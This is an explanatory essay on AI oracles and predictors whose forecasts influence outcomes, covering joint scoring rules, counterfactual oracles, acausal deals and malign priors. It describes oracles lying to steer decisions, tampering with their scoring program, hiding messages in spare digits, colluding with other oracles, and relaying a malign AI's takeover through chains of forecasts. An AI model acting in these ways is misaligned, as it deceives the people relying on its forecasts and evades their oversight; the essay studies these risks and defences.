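The hospital needs to know how much extra care would help. It could ask for two forecasts, the risk of death with extra care and the risk without it. The true answers are 20% and 90% whatever the predictor announces, because the announcement affects patients only through the hospital's decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if one knows only which things influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the factors it is conditional on cover every route from the forecast to the outcome.

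The hospital can score only the forecast for the action it takes. If the predictor answers honestly, the patients get extra care and its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it falsely puts the risk with extra care at 95%, the hospital withholds the care and never finds out that the forecast was false. The predictor is then scored only on its forecast for patients without extra care, where its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

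Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that this is unavoidable with a single predictor if the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best and the scoring rule treats all outcomes alike. Hudson discusses two ways around their result. The decision-maker could choose at random, giving every action some chance, but few hospitals would withhold life-saving care to get honest forecasts. Or it could reward the predictor according to how good the outcome is, which again requires somebody to specify what counts as good.

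### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's own solution is a joint scoring rule, which pays each predictor for being more accurate than the others. With $n$ predictors, predictor $i$ receives

$$S_i = s(p_i, y) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} s(p_j, y)$$

where $s$ is an ordinary proper score (higher is better), $y$ is the outcome, and all the forecasts are for the action actually taken. The payments add up to zero. If an action makes the outcome easier to predict, everyone's ordinary score rises by the same amount and the gains cancel out, so predictors with the same information have no reason to steer the decision.

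The decision-maker also needs a rule for when the predictors disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the most favourable forecast for each action and then takes the action that looks best. Suppose two predictors both forecast a 90% risk of death without extra care and, falsely, a 95% risk with it. The hospital withholds the care and both score zero. If one predictor changes its 95% forecast to the true figure of 20%, the hospital believes it and provides the care. The honest predictor's expected loss is then 0.16 and the other's is 0.75² + 0.16 = 0.7225. The honest predictor therefore has an expected score of 0.5625, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium.

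False optimism fails too. Suppose both predictors put the risk without extra care at only 10%. The hospital withholds the care, and both are badly wrong. Either predictor could gain 0.8² = 0.64 by reporting 90% instead. This wouldn't change the decision, because the hospital would still believe the other predictor.

Hudson's theorem covers any number of actions and two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the action it would have taken if it had known those probabilities, and every predictor is honest about that action. Honesty about the other actions doesn't lower a predictor's score, but the rule doesn't strictly require it. A decision-maker can get honest forecasts for all the actions it finds acceptable by randomising among them, without risking a terrible action. A second theorem shows that, among scoring rules that treat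 outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve the result, so developers are unlikely to get honest conditional forecasts by accident.

The assumption that predictors share the same information matters a great deal. Suppose the second predictor wrongly believes that extra care is slightly harmful, and puts the risk at 50% without it and 55% with it. If the first predictor is honest, the hospital provides the care and the first predictor gains (0.55 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.12. If it falsely reports a 95% risk with extra care, the hospital relies on the second predictor's figures and withholds the care, and the first predictor gains (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. If predictors have different information, each does best when the decision-maker takes the action its rival is most wrong about.

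Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker favoured actions with higher expected payoffs. In training, Hudson deliberately rewarded the models for influencing the decision. Models trained with an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions they steered the decision-maker towards, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose briefly and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's payoff stopped improving. With zero-sum scores, both kinds of accuracy and the payoff kept rising.

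In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the decision. Zero-sum training against an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as removing the reward for influence. Training with two slightly different forecasts from the same model, made by randomly switching off parts of the network, worked faster and removed more of the manipulation. This is mildly encouraging for cases where predictors disagree slightly, but two models with separate sources of information might differ much more than two versions of one model.

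The method also assumes that the forecasts go to a single decision-maker who sticks to a known rule, and that they affect the outcome only through that decision-maker's choice. A regulator deciding whether to guarantee a bank's deposits could use the method, as long as depositors never saw the forecasts. If they did, a forecast of a run "without a guarantee" could start one before the regulator had decided.

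A predictor can also influence what happens when the actions it is asked about are vague. If a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, the predictor could still affect what they order. More specific actions reduce this problem but make the list of actions longer. Hudson shows that the decision-maker can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so about ten comparisons are enough for 1,000 actions.

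### Reporting a set of probabilities

Depositors read the news, so forecasts about them can change what they do. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) proposes a method for public forecasts like these. Heitzig accepts that forecasts influence people, since people ask for them in order to act on them. He objects to hiding forecasts because a forecast for a world where nobody reads it is wrong about a world where somebody does. He sees danger in the oracle's freedom to choose between fixed points, and to remove it, he has the oracle report a set of probabilities determined by a rule fixed in advance.

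Let $f(C)$ be the probability of the event if the oracle reports the set $C$. If it reports the empty set, which amounts to declining to answer, the probability is the baseline $f(\emptyset)$. Heitzig requires that

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

Readers may narrow the reported set to any part $C'$ and act on that. The reported set must contain exactly the probabilities that can result from these choices. Several sets may satisfy this condition, but the Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that one of them lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

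If the oracle may report only intervals and its readers meet two conditions, the answer is the interval from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach from there. The first condition is that the event's probability changes continuously with the forecast and never falls as the forecast rises. The second is that when readers see a range, the resulting probability lies within the range of probabilities that the individual values would have produced. Suppose the election candidate would win with probability 0.4 without a forecast. Announcing 0.4 would raise that to 0.5, announcing 0.5 would raise it to 0.55, and so on towards 0.6. The oracle therefore reports "40% to 60%".

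The bank run example has a jump at 0.3, but one can still work out the smallest interval if depositors meet the condition about ranges. If the chance of a run without any forecast is 5%, the oracle reports 5% and depositors stay calm. A predictor that chose the best-scoring fixed point would have announced 98%. But if rumours have already raised the baseline to 40%, the oracle reports "40% to 98%". Every number in that range is high enough to cause a panic, so a run almost certainly follows. The rule prevents the oracle from choosing to cause a run, but a truthful report can still cause one.

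The smallest set can also leave out possibilities that readers would want to know about. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed. A forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if announced, and the baseline is 40%. The founder finds wide ranges unsettling, which breaks the condition about ranges. Without the restriction to intervals, the smallest set consists of everything from 10% to about 26%, plus a few scattered values up to 40%, so it omits the optimistic fixed points at 80% and 90%. A variant that must include every fixed point gives "10% to 90%". Heitzig leaves open which is better. For the bank, the variant would report "5% to 98%", which is too wide to be of much use to a worried depositor.

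The method also requires the predictor to estimate how people would react to each set the oracle might announce. A predictor with goals of its own could regain its influence by distorting those estimates. As a safeguard, Heitzig proposes training the predictor only for accuracy and having a separate program search for the answer, with no learning signal passing back from the search. But accuracy can be measured only for reports the oracle publishes, and he lists estimating the reactions to all the others as an open problem. The pricing firm had the same difficulty, since nobody can observe how depositors would react to "5% to 98%" without announcing it to them.

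## Counterfactual oracles and deals between predictors

Heitzig's oracle has to estimate how people would react to reports it never publishes. A counterfactual oracle avoids this because its developers reward it only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed it for the worst case. They assume that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it and so bring it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove its motive to manipulate people, but would also leave it no reason to answer well.

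### Scoring only the hidden answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to hide a small share of the answers:

1. The oracle gives an answer $o$ about some quantity $F$, such as a company's profit next quarter.
2. A random draw then decides whether to hide the answer. Hiding it is the erasure event, $E$, and might have a probability of 1%.
3. If $E$ doesn't happen, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
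4. If $E$ happens, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it.

The oracle's reward is therefore

$$R' = I_E R$$

where $R$ is the score and $I_E$ is 1 if $E$ happens and 0 if it doesn't. Manipulating readers gains the oracle nothing, because whenever there are readers its reward is already fixed at zero. Under a proper scoring rule, its best answer is the expected value of $F$ given that $E$ happens, and the answer can't influence that value:

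$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o)$$

In the bank run example, depositors who hear no forecast start a run with probability 5%. A counterfactual oracle would forecast 5%, with no incentive to give the self-fulfilling 98%. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, a real one in which people read the answer and a hypothetical one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the hypothetical copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the real one.

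The drawback is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the resulting error by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a public forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. With a public forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without a forecast therefore earned 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicted 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error on hidden answers fell to zero, but when people read a forecast, the company earned 30% more than predicted, an average squared error of about 19.

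For some questions, people need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants a warning that will turn out false because people acted on it.

The automatic system must also be able to score the answer. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment when the answer stays hidden. The pricing firm from the first section would have to commit to charging €12 whenever erasure hid the forecast for that price, even if the hidden forecast predicted poor results.

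### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the design in machine learning terms. An erasure event is a case that developers use for training. Developers train the oracle by supervised learning, in which a simple program measures how far its answer is from the correct one. The oracle must have no influence on the correct answer. The oracle also keeps learning while people use it, so it can adjust as the world changes.

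The random draw comes after the oracle has answered, so if the oracle can't predict the draw, it can't tell the cases used for training from the ones people will rely on. Wei Dai quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's conclusion that a system which behaves well in the training cases must therefore behave well in the others. The same argument doesn't hold for training on historical data, because a model may be able to tell a question about last year from one about next year.

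The method is slow. If erasure hides 1% of answers, people have to ask about a hundred questions for each training example, and a question about next year takes a year to score. Developers would probably train the oracle on historical data first and use the hidden answers to correct it.

Wei Dai also thinks it misleading to call the design safe, partly because training may produce a model with the wrong aim. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Alex Turner objected that the scoring program is a physical system that a capable oracle might tamper with. One model might try to be close to the correct answer, while another tried to make the program register a low error. The two would behave identically until the second could tamper with the program. Wei Dai replied that even the first might change the outcome to fit its answer, if it could escape its confinement. Developers want a model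 that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it does. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent.

A model might also sacrifice accuracy now to make later questions easier. Another participant described a training method that scrambles a model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. This method should, if run for long enough, produce a model that succeeds in all future cases, possibly by influencing what those cases are. Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its error on the current case, doesn't directly favour such behaviour, but the participants disagreed about whether the behaviour could arise anyway.

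### What erasure leaves in place

Erasure stops people from reading an oracle's answer, but not from reading other forecasts. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine two AI companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if nobody will see its own answer, while taking into account that people will probably see the other's.

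The bank run shows how this can defeat the design. Suppose two news agencies each publish forecasts from a counterfactual oracle, and each independently hides 1% of them. If the second oracle says 97%, depositors will probably panic even when the first oracle's answer stays hidden. The first oracle should then put the chance of a run at

$$0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.05 \approx 97\%$$

The same reasoning gives 97% for the second oracle. Both oracles forecast honestly, and neither would gain by changing its forecast, yet the two forecasts together cause the run. A pair of low forecasts would also have been consistent, so the problem of several fixed points occurs again. A single company can create this problem by asking the same question twice in different words. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle a question when the first oracle's answer has been erased,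 because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

An oracle's silence can also lead people to build a successor. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that predicts what would happen if it didn't exist. If the question is important, people in that world would presumably build another oracle to answer it. That oracle would likewise predict a world with its own successor, and so on until the answers settled on a fixed point. One could instead ask about a world in which oracles are impossible. Because that world is very different from the real one, it might still contain useful safety research but not good advice on how to delay the release of a dangerous AI. It also provides no outcomes to train on. A commenter on their post suggested a smaller change, in which oracles exist but nobody can ever read their answers. People in that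 world would have no reason to build a second oracle, but there would still be no outcomes to train on.

A third route is through AIs that predict the oracle. A trading firm with a good enough model of the oracle can work out the hidden answer and trade on it. A different answer would have led to a different prediction and different trades, so the price depends on the oracle's answer. Erasure hides one output, but a rival may still know the question, the training data or even the code.

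### Ignoring consequences altogether

All these problems would disappear if an oracle ignored all effects of its answers when choosing them. Rubi and Johannes call such an oracle consequence-blind. A counterfactual oracle needn't be consequence-blind, and they compare it to a person who is asked whether Harry Potter would beat Superman. The person knows that the question is about fiction, but may still pick the answer that will impress their friends. Likewise, an oracle could make predictions about a world where nobody reads them, but skew them to influence the real world.

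Consequence-blindness is hard to specify because an answer can have several kinds of effect. It can change the outcome in question or the questions people ask later. It can also be evidence of what similar oracles will say. An oracle might ignore one of these and exploit another. When an oracle is trained on historical data, its answers have no effects, so an oracle that would exploit every effect gets the same score as one that would exploit none. Rubi and Johannes conclude that nobody knows how to train for full consequence-blindness and that it is unlikely to arise by default.

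They are somewhat hopeful because reporting a probability takes less work than calculating which report would score best, so training may favour the simpler procedure. But a model that searched for the best-scoring answer, as Hudson fears, would already be doing that extra calculation.

Developers could also try to keep the oracle from knowing that it exists. This would require removing a great deal of knowledge, since a model might infer its own existence from the fact that machines can make predictions. Another option is to have the oracle predict what would happen if it were replaced by a simple stand-in that always gives the same forecast. This gives a single answer, but the answer depends on the stand-in's forecast. In the bank example, the oracle would forecast 5% if the stand-in always gave 10%, and 98% if it always gave 50%.

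*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes that training be consequence-invariant, meaning that the effects of deployed predictions never influence which predictor training selects. The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers. As a formal test, the paper relabels future events in ways that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a future toss of a fair coin. A consequence-invariant predictor gives the same answer to a question before and after the relabelling, so it can't prefer heads. But the paper's safety guarantee covers only one predictor, and whether it holds when several interact remains open.

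### Two decision theories

When several oracles interact, much depends on how each of them makes decisions.

Unlike the evidential view, causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects, so in the earlier prisoner's dilemma it recommends defecting even against an exact copy.

An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its choice as determining what its decision procedure outputs wherever that procedure runs, including in copies of the agent and in other agents' predictions of it. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself, because the copy will then cooperate too.

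Few academic philosophers accept the second theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed their paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper. He explains why he thinks the theory is wrong in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An AI could reason this way even if Schwarz is right, so the theory is still relevant to safety.

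Functional decision theory makes acausal deals possible. In such a deal, agents that can't communicate cooperate because each acts on its prediction of the other.

### The bucket chain

In 2019, Armstrong ran a contest for ideas about how to use oracles safely. In one entry, a forum user called cousin_it suggested that the person asking promise that, if the oracle stayed silent, they would spend a week watching events and then write the most useful possible message to their past self. The oracle would try to predict that message. People could repeat the procedure to relay messages from further in the future, but cousin_it warned that a future malign AI could take over the chain of messages.

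Armstrong worked out how this could happen even with ordinary forecasts. Suppose a company runs a new counterfactual oracle every day, and each one forecasts a share price two days ahead. Suppose also that a malign AI will arise on day 100 if all the oracles are honest.

1. The oracle of day 99 forecasts the price on day 101. If erasure hides its answer, the malign AI arrives on day 100 as expected, takes control and can make the price match the forecast exactly.
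2. The AI will do this only if the forecast contains a message that would have led people to launch the AI on day 99, had they read it.
3. The oracle expects this and includes the message. In the 99% of cases in which people read the forecast, the AI arrives a day early.
4. The oracle of day 98 forecasts the price on day 100. It can expect a malign AI on day 99, which can offer it the same deal.

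The argument repeats until it reaches the first oracle. A longer chain is no weaker, because each oracle relies only on the next one, whose forecast people will probably read. But the forecasts must overlap in time, and each message must produce an AI early enough to control the outcome the previous oracle is predicting.

A small chance of a reward can be enough. Suppose an honest forecast typically misses the price by €1, so that its expected squared error is 1. Changing the forecast by a tenth of a cent to encode part of a message adds only a millionth to that. An oracle that simply minimised its expected error would accept the deal if it saw more than about a one-in-a-million chance that the AI would fix the price. (Three spare digits carry only about ten bits, so the full message would need a long answer or a great many forecasts.)

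The condition that Wei Dai identified is harder to meet. The AI that sets the price, like the malign author of a fake research paper, has already taken over its own world. Only an AI in another world, where people read the message, benefits. So the first AI must be willing to give something up in a world where it gets nothing in return.

Decision theorists study this kind of choice in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, causal decision theory recommends keeping the money. Functional decision theory recommends paying, because the same decision procedure would have earned $10,000 after heads. A malign AI that followed causal decision theory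 would not fix the price, which would break the chain. The oracle needs only causal reasoning, since it is just predicting that an AI will fix the price.

Relying on this condition would be risky, because nobody can choose how a future hostile AI makes decisions, and moving one share price would take little effort for an AI that controlled the world. But the chain can only speed up the arrival of a malign AI, not create one that would never have arisen. As cousin_it pointed out, relying on oracles for safety research makes matters worse, because if the research fails without their answers, a malign AI becomes more likely in exactly the worlds the oracles are predicting.

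### Collusion between two oracles

Two oracles can make an acausal deal that creates a malign AI that would not otherwise have existed. Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle. Each oracle can give an honest answer or one that leads its readers to build an AI that will reward the other oracle. If the first oracle's answer is erased, people will probably still read the second's. If the second oracle has given the manipulative answer, the AI they build will give the first oracle a perfect score. Each oracle helps the other only when its own answer is read, and in that case its own reward is zero anyway.

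Let $e$ be the probability that erasure hides the other oracle's answer. The gain $G$ is how much the malign AI can improve on an honest oracle's score. The loss $L$ is how much a manipulative answer costs when both answers stay hidden, so that nobody builds the AI. If both oracles manipulate, the deal pays when

$$(1-e)\,G > e\,L$$

With $e = 0.01$, $G = 0.2$ and $L = 1$, the left side is 0.198 and the right side is 0.01, so the deal is well worth making.

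To see how each oracle would decide, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on average, a perfect score is 1, and a manipulative answer that no AI rewards scores −0.2. Suppose also that the AI leaves an honest oracle's score unchanged. The table shows one oracle's expected score when erasure hides its answer:

| This oracle | Other oracle is honest | Other oracle manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 |
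| Manipulates | −0.2 | 0.988 |

Two identical oracles that follow functional decision theory will both manipulate, because each treats its choice as settling the other's, and 0.988 is better than 0.8. Armstrong considers two causal oracles safe. With these numbers, a causal oracle will be honest unless it is more than about 84% sure that the other will manipulate. But if both are that sure, both will manipulate, and neither could do better by being honest alone, so causal reasoning doesn't guarantee safety by itself.

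Armstrong showed that a mixed pair, with one causal and one functional oracle, is dangerous too. If the oracles know each other's code, the functional oracle can commit itself to manipulating. The causal oracle predicts this, which puts it in the right-hand column of the table, so it manipulates as well. A company that built a causal oracle would therefore still be at risk if another company built a functional one.

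Erasing answers more often would help only if manipulation caused the oracles a substantial loss. If the loss is 1, the deal stops benefiting them once each company erases more than a sixth of its answers. If the oracles can hide their messages in unimportant digits and the loss is only 0.001, the companies would have to erase 99.5% of their answers.

Two oracles might even coordinate without choosing to. One commenter imagined an oracle that predicts share prices and another that predicts crop yields, each by simulating a world without itself. Suppose both forecasts contain the code of the same malign AI. In the first oracle's simulation, people read the crop forecast and run the AI, which moves share prices so that they spell out its code. This makes the first oracle's forecast correct, and the second's is correct by the same reasoning. The argument shows that such a pair of forecasts could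 be consistent, but gives no reason to expect two real oracles to produce it rather than one of the harmless pairs.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a short list of safe answers. Even if five bits from one oracle are safe, two oracles can combine their answers into a dangerous ten-bit message, chosen from 1,024 possibilities. If they answer in turn, the second can see the first one's half of the message and complete it, so they need no acausal deal. Counterfactual oracles have no reason to do this, since neither is rewarded when people read its half.

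Nobody has observed either the bucket chain or this kind of collusion. Both arguments mostly concern an oracle that searches for the answer with the highest expected score. An oracle that reported its best estimate would have no incentive to add a message, but developers can't tell from historical training data which kind they have built.

### Breaking the links

Joint erasure addresses the problem most directly. Developers would score an oracle only when its own answer stays hidden, along with every other oracle's answer due to be published before its forecast resolves. In the bank example, both oracles would then say 5%. No oracle's message could reward another oracle either, so both the collusion and the backward steps of the chain would fail. Only the first link would remain, in which a malign AI arises without any oracle's help before the forecast resolves.

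If ten oracles each independently hid 1% of their answers, all ten would be silent together only once in $10^{20}$ occasions, which is far too rare. Competing companies would have to share one random draw that erased all their forecasts at once. They would also have to agree on what counts as an oracle, and Rubi and Johannes doubt that a clean definition exists, because trading programs and even people make self-fulfilling forecasts. Holtman's version of the counterfactual oracle avoids real erasures by having the oracle plan as if its readers always saw a blank screen. The oracle could also plan as if every oracle's screen were blank, but it would have to learn what happens in such a world without ever seeing it. Holtman suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to some unrelated question.

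A company could do something similar with its own oracles by switching them all off after each erasure until the hidden forecast resolves. For a daily oracle that forecasts a week ahead and hides 1% of its answers, this would mean about seven days off for every hundred days of operation. cousin_it called this a big improvement and suggested insurance to cover the lost income. The shutdowns don't protect against other companies' oracles.

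If oracles forecast only a few minutes ahead, a malign AI has only those minutes to take over the world and arrange their rewards. Armstrong suggests allowing longer answers when the horizon is shorter. But short horizons rule out the most valuable questions, such as how a research field will develop over ten years.

Developers could also agree on a date by which every earlier forecast must resolve. If the date were 1 January 2030, no AI that arose later could reward an oracle for any forecast made before it. The agreement would be hard to keep, because by 30 December 2029 nobody could ask about anything more than two days away, and a company that broke the rule would have the only long-range forecasts on the market. The agreement also wouldn't protect against a malign AI that arises before the date, including one that two colluding oracles create.

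### An oracle that refuses every deal

Armstrong's last proposal changes the oracle's decision rule, so it doesn't require everyone to coordinate. He calls it anti-functional decision theory. The oracle decides in two steps:

1. It assumes that its decision procedure will output some harmless default, such as a blank answer, wherever that procedure runs or another agent predicts it. It works out how everyone else would respond.
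2. It treats those responses as fixed and chooses the answer with the best effects for itself, as causal decision theory would.

In the collusion example, the first oracle starts by assuming that it will output a blank. The second oracle would then have no partner, so it would earn −0.2 by manipulating and 0.8 by being honest. The first oracle concludes that the second will be honest, so its own best answer is also honest. If the second oracle correctly predicts this, it has no reason to manipulate.

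Armstrong concedes several weaknesses. The second oracle can bluff by seeming committed to manipulating no matter what the first one does. If the first oracle believes this, it will assume it is in the right-hand column of the table and manipulate too. The first oracle therefore has to recognise that the commitment isn't in the second oracle's interest. It also has to consider whether an earlier AI built the second oracle so that it could only manipulate, in order to force the deal.

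The rule also gives the oracle false beliefs about the world, because others respond to what it actually does and not to the default. For example, the firm and the rival each choose Friday or Saturday for a sale, and the firm wants a different day from the rival. If the firm's default is Friday, it assumes the rival will pick Friday, so it picks Saturday. A rival that knows the rule will also pick Saturday and win every week.

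An agent that follows the rule also defects against its own copy in the prisoner's dilemma, so it would do better with a different rule and has a reason to design successors that follow one. Armstrong accepts that developers would have to prevent both training and the oracle itself from removing the rule. They would first have to instil it, but Rubi and Johannes point out that a clever oracle willing to make acausal deals would behave just like a causal one on the training examples.

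Even if one company uses the rule, two functional oracles elsewhere could still collude. According to Armstrong, a group of counterfactual oracles is safe if all but one of them follow the rule.

Finally, the oracle has to know which oracle it is. If it thinks it might be one of several copies, or a simulation of itself, even ordinary causal reasoning will lead it to ask which policy would be best for all of them, and deals become possible again. Armstrong suggests telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, answering this question, and that it should act as if this were true even if it isn't. A commenter replied that a distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle along with that instruction, so the oracle couldn't work out where it was from the words "this box".

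## Agents that simulate the predictor to change its beliefs

An oracle that can't tell whether it is the original or a copy can be manipulated even if it refuses every deal. In *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, Yudkowsky (2016) imagines a distant, powerful agent that runs many copies of AIs like ours. The copies get the same inputs as the original and can't tell that they are copies. An AI that suspects this may conclude that it is probably a copy too, and that what it sees next depends on what the distant agent decides to show it. The agent can then influence the AI's forecasts by choosing what to show the copies. Writers on AI safety call this anthropic capture.

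### Copies of the predictor

*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives an example with an honest oracle. Humanity has a territorial dispute with neighbouring aliens and asks the oracle how likely the president is to approve of the decision ten years later, first if humanity goes to war and then if it gives in. By any normal calculation, war looks better. But the oracle knows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, and it considers whether it is in one itself.

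Suppose the normal calculation gives a 90% chance of approval after a war and 30% after giving in. Suppose also that the aliens run simulations of the oracle in which every war ends in disaster and every concession turns out well. If the oracle gives probability $s$ to being in one of these simulations, its forecasts are

$$\text{war: } 0.9(1-s) \qquad\qquad \text{giving in: } 0.3(1-s) + s$$

At $s = 99\%$, the forecasts are 0.9% for war and 99.3% for giving in. Giving in looks better whenever $s$ exceeds 37.5%. The oracle reports what it believes and has no preference about the war. If humanity gives in, nobody will find out that the forecast for war was wrong.

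How large $s$ gets depends on how the oracle counts copies. Suppose it assigns a 1% chance to somebody running a million copies of it. One rule gives each possible world extra weight for every copy it contains, so the odds of being a copy are 0.01 × 1,000,000 to 1, or 10,000 to 1. Another rule keeps the probability of that world at 1% and divides it equally among the million copies and the original, so the chance of being a copy is just under 1%. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and in this example the rule the oracle uses determines whether there is a war.

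Yudkowsky expects the attack to work by default under three conditions:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, treating itself as part of the world.
2. It believes that distant superintelligences probably follow a decision theory like functional decision theory, and that they care what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Changing its beliefs about its surroundings can redirect its goals.

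As an example of the third condition, Yudkowsky describes an AI that tries to do what its programmers really want, and identifies the programmers as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it concludes that a distant agent causes them, it will serve that agent. A pure predictor has no goal to redirect, but people act on its forecasts, so changing its beliefs is enough to influence what they do.

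Nothing has to travel from the distant agent to the AI. The harm comes from the AI's own model of that agent, and an AI that never thought about such agents would be unaffected by any number of copies. In fact the distant agent would rather not run the copies at all, as long as the AI believes in them. But even running them would be a bargain if it brought control of everything the AI's civilisation might go on to own. (The idea began as a defence. In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested that a friendly AI could use simulations to influence an unfriendly one.)

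### Can the predictor learn that it isn't a copy?

Yudkowsky credits Paul Christiano with noticing the security problem, but Christiano was fairly relaxed about it. In the comments below the essay on the website Arbital, he distinguished two cases.

In the milder case, the AI makes a small number of errors because of its beliefs about simulations. People correct each error, which limits the total damage. This only helps if a few errors can't be catastrophic. Christiano called that a very hard constraint, because every prediction system could make the same error at once and keep making it until somebody intervened. He thought engineers would face similar constraints anyway, for less weird reasons.

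In the worse case, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano regarded this as a failure of learning, because after a hundred wrong predictions that a simulator would intervene, the AI should conclude that such predictions are generally wrong.

He also pointed out that some predictors avoid extreme confidence from the start. AIXI, a theoretical agent, weighs every computable hypothesis, including some quite simple ones that contradict the simulation argument. It might assign a probability of 50% or even 99.999% to being in a simulation, but not the even higher probability that counting copies can produce.

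Suppose a hypothesis with no simulators in it starts with a probability of 0.001% and predicts ordinary events correctly. Whenever the AI gives more than half its probability to an intervention that doesn't happen, Bayes' rule at least doubles the probability of that hypothesis. After sixteen such errors it would be above 65%, which leaves too little probability on interventions for a seventeenth. Sixteen errors would be tolerable in weather forecasts but not in forecasts about wars.

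Wei Dai raised a complication, quoted in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025). Simulators can stop a simulation soon after intervening in it and use the computer to start a new one from the real world's current state. New simulated copies of the AI then replace the ones that its evidence has ruled out, however long it goes without seeing anything strange.

Wyeth answers that a hypothesis about an intervention must also specify when it happens, which makes the hypothesis longer and so less probable. Few moments have short descriptions, so the AI should eventually give little weight to a possible intervention. This could take a long time, because specifying one day in a million takes only about 20 bits. Wyeth accepts that the prospect of an intervention could influence the AI for many years, particularly around important decisions.

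Another participant in the Arbital discussion doubted that the AI would be mistaken in believing it is a copy. If the AI models the distant agent well enough to detect a bluff, the agent will really run the million copies, since simulating an early AI takes it very little computation. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. The belief would be true for the million copies and false only for the AI whose forecasts people are using.

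### A universe inside a short program

A related argument applies to a predictor that never asks where it is. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, which weights hypotheses by the length of the program that computes them. The probability of a string of data $x$ is

$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where $U(p)$ is what program $p$ prints and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore has 1,024 times the weight. To predict what follows 0101, one compares the probabilities of 01010 and 01011. How long a program takes to run makes no difference.

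The shortest program for a task may work indirectly, by running a second program written in a different language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) illustrates this with an invented version of the programming language Python in which every letter of a command must appear ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and Python has a command, `exec`, that runs quoted text as code. So the shortest way to write almost anything is to spell out `exec` with the repeated letters and put an ordinary Python program in the quotes. Any safety feature of the new language would be useless, because nearly every short program would bypass it.

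The Solomonoff prior might have a similar loophole. To predict what a person will type, a program could simulate the person, the Earth or the whole universe. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, the program that simulates it might be the shortest.

Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post. It goes roughly as follows:

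1. A predictor uses the Solomonoff prior to predict data from a camera, and people base important decisions on the predictions.
2. An honest program for the data is fairly long, because it must specify the laws of our universe and then find this particular camera.
3. Some very short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves and spreads.
4. The inhabitants work out that their universe is a short program, and that somebody using the prior may be reading part of it as a prediction.
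5. They look for situations in which people rely on the prior for important decisions, pick one at random, and reproduce its data in the parts of their universe that a program would most easily read.
6. Where they happen to have picked our camera, their program predicts our data correctly and keeps its weight. At a decisive moment they change the output to get something they want.

Xu argues that a program needs no extra length to predict honestly at first and then turn malign. Nobody has to write the change into the program, because its inhabitants decide on it themselves.

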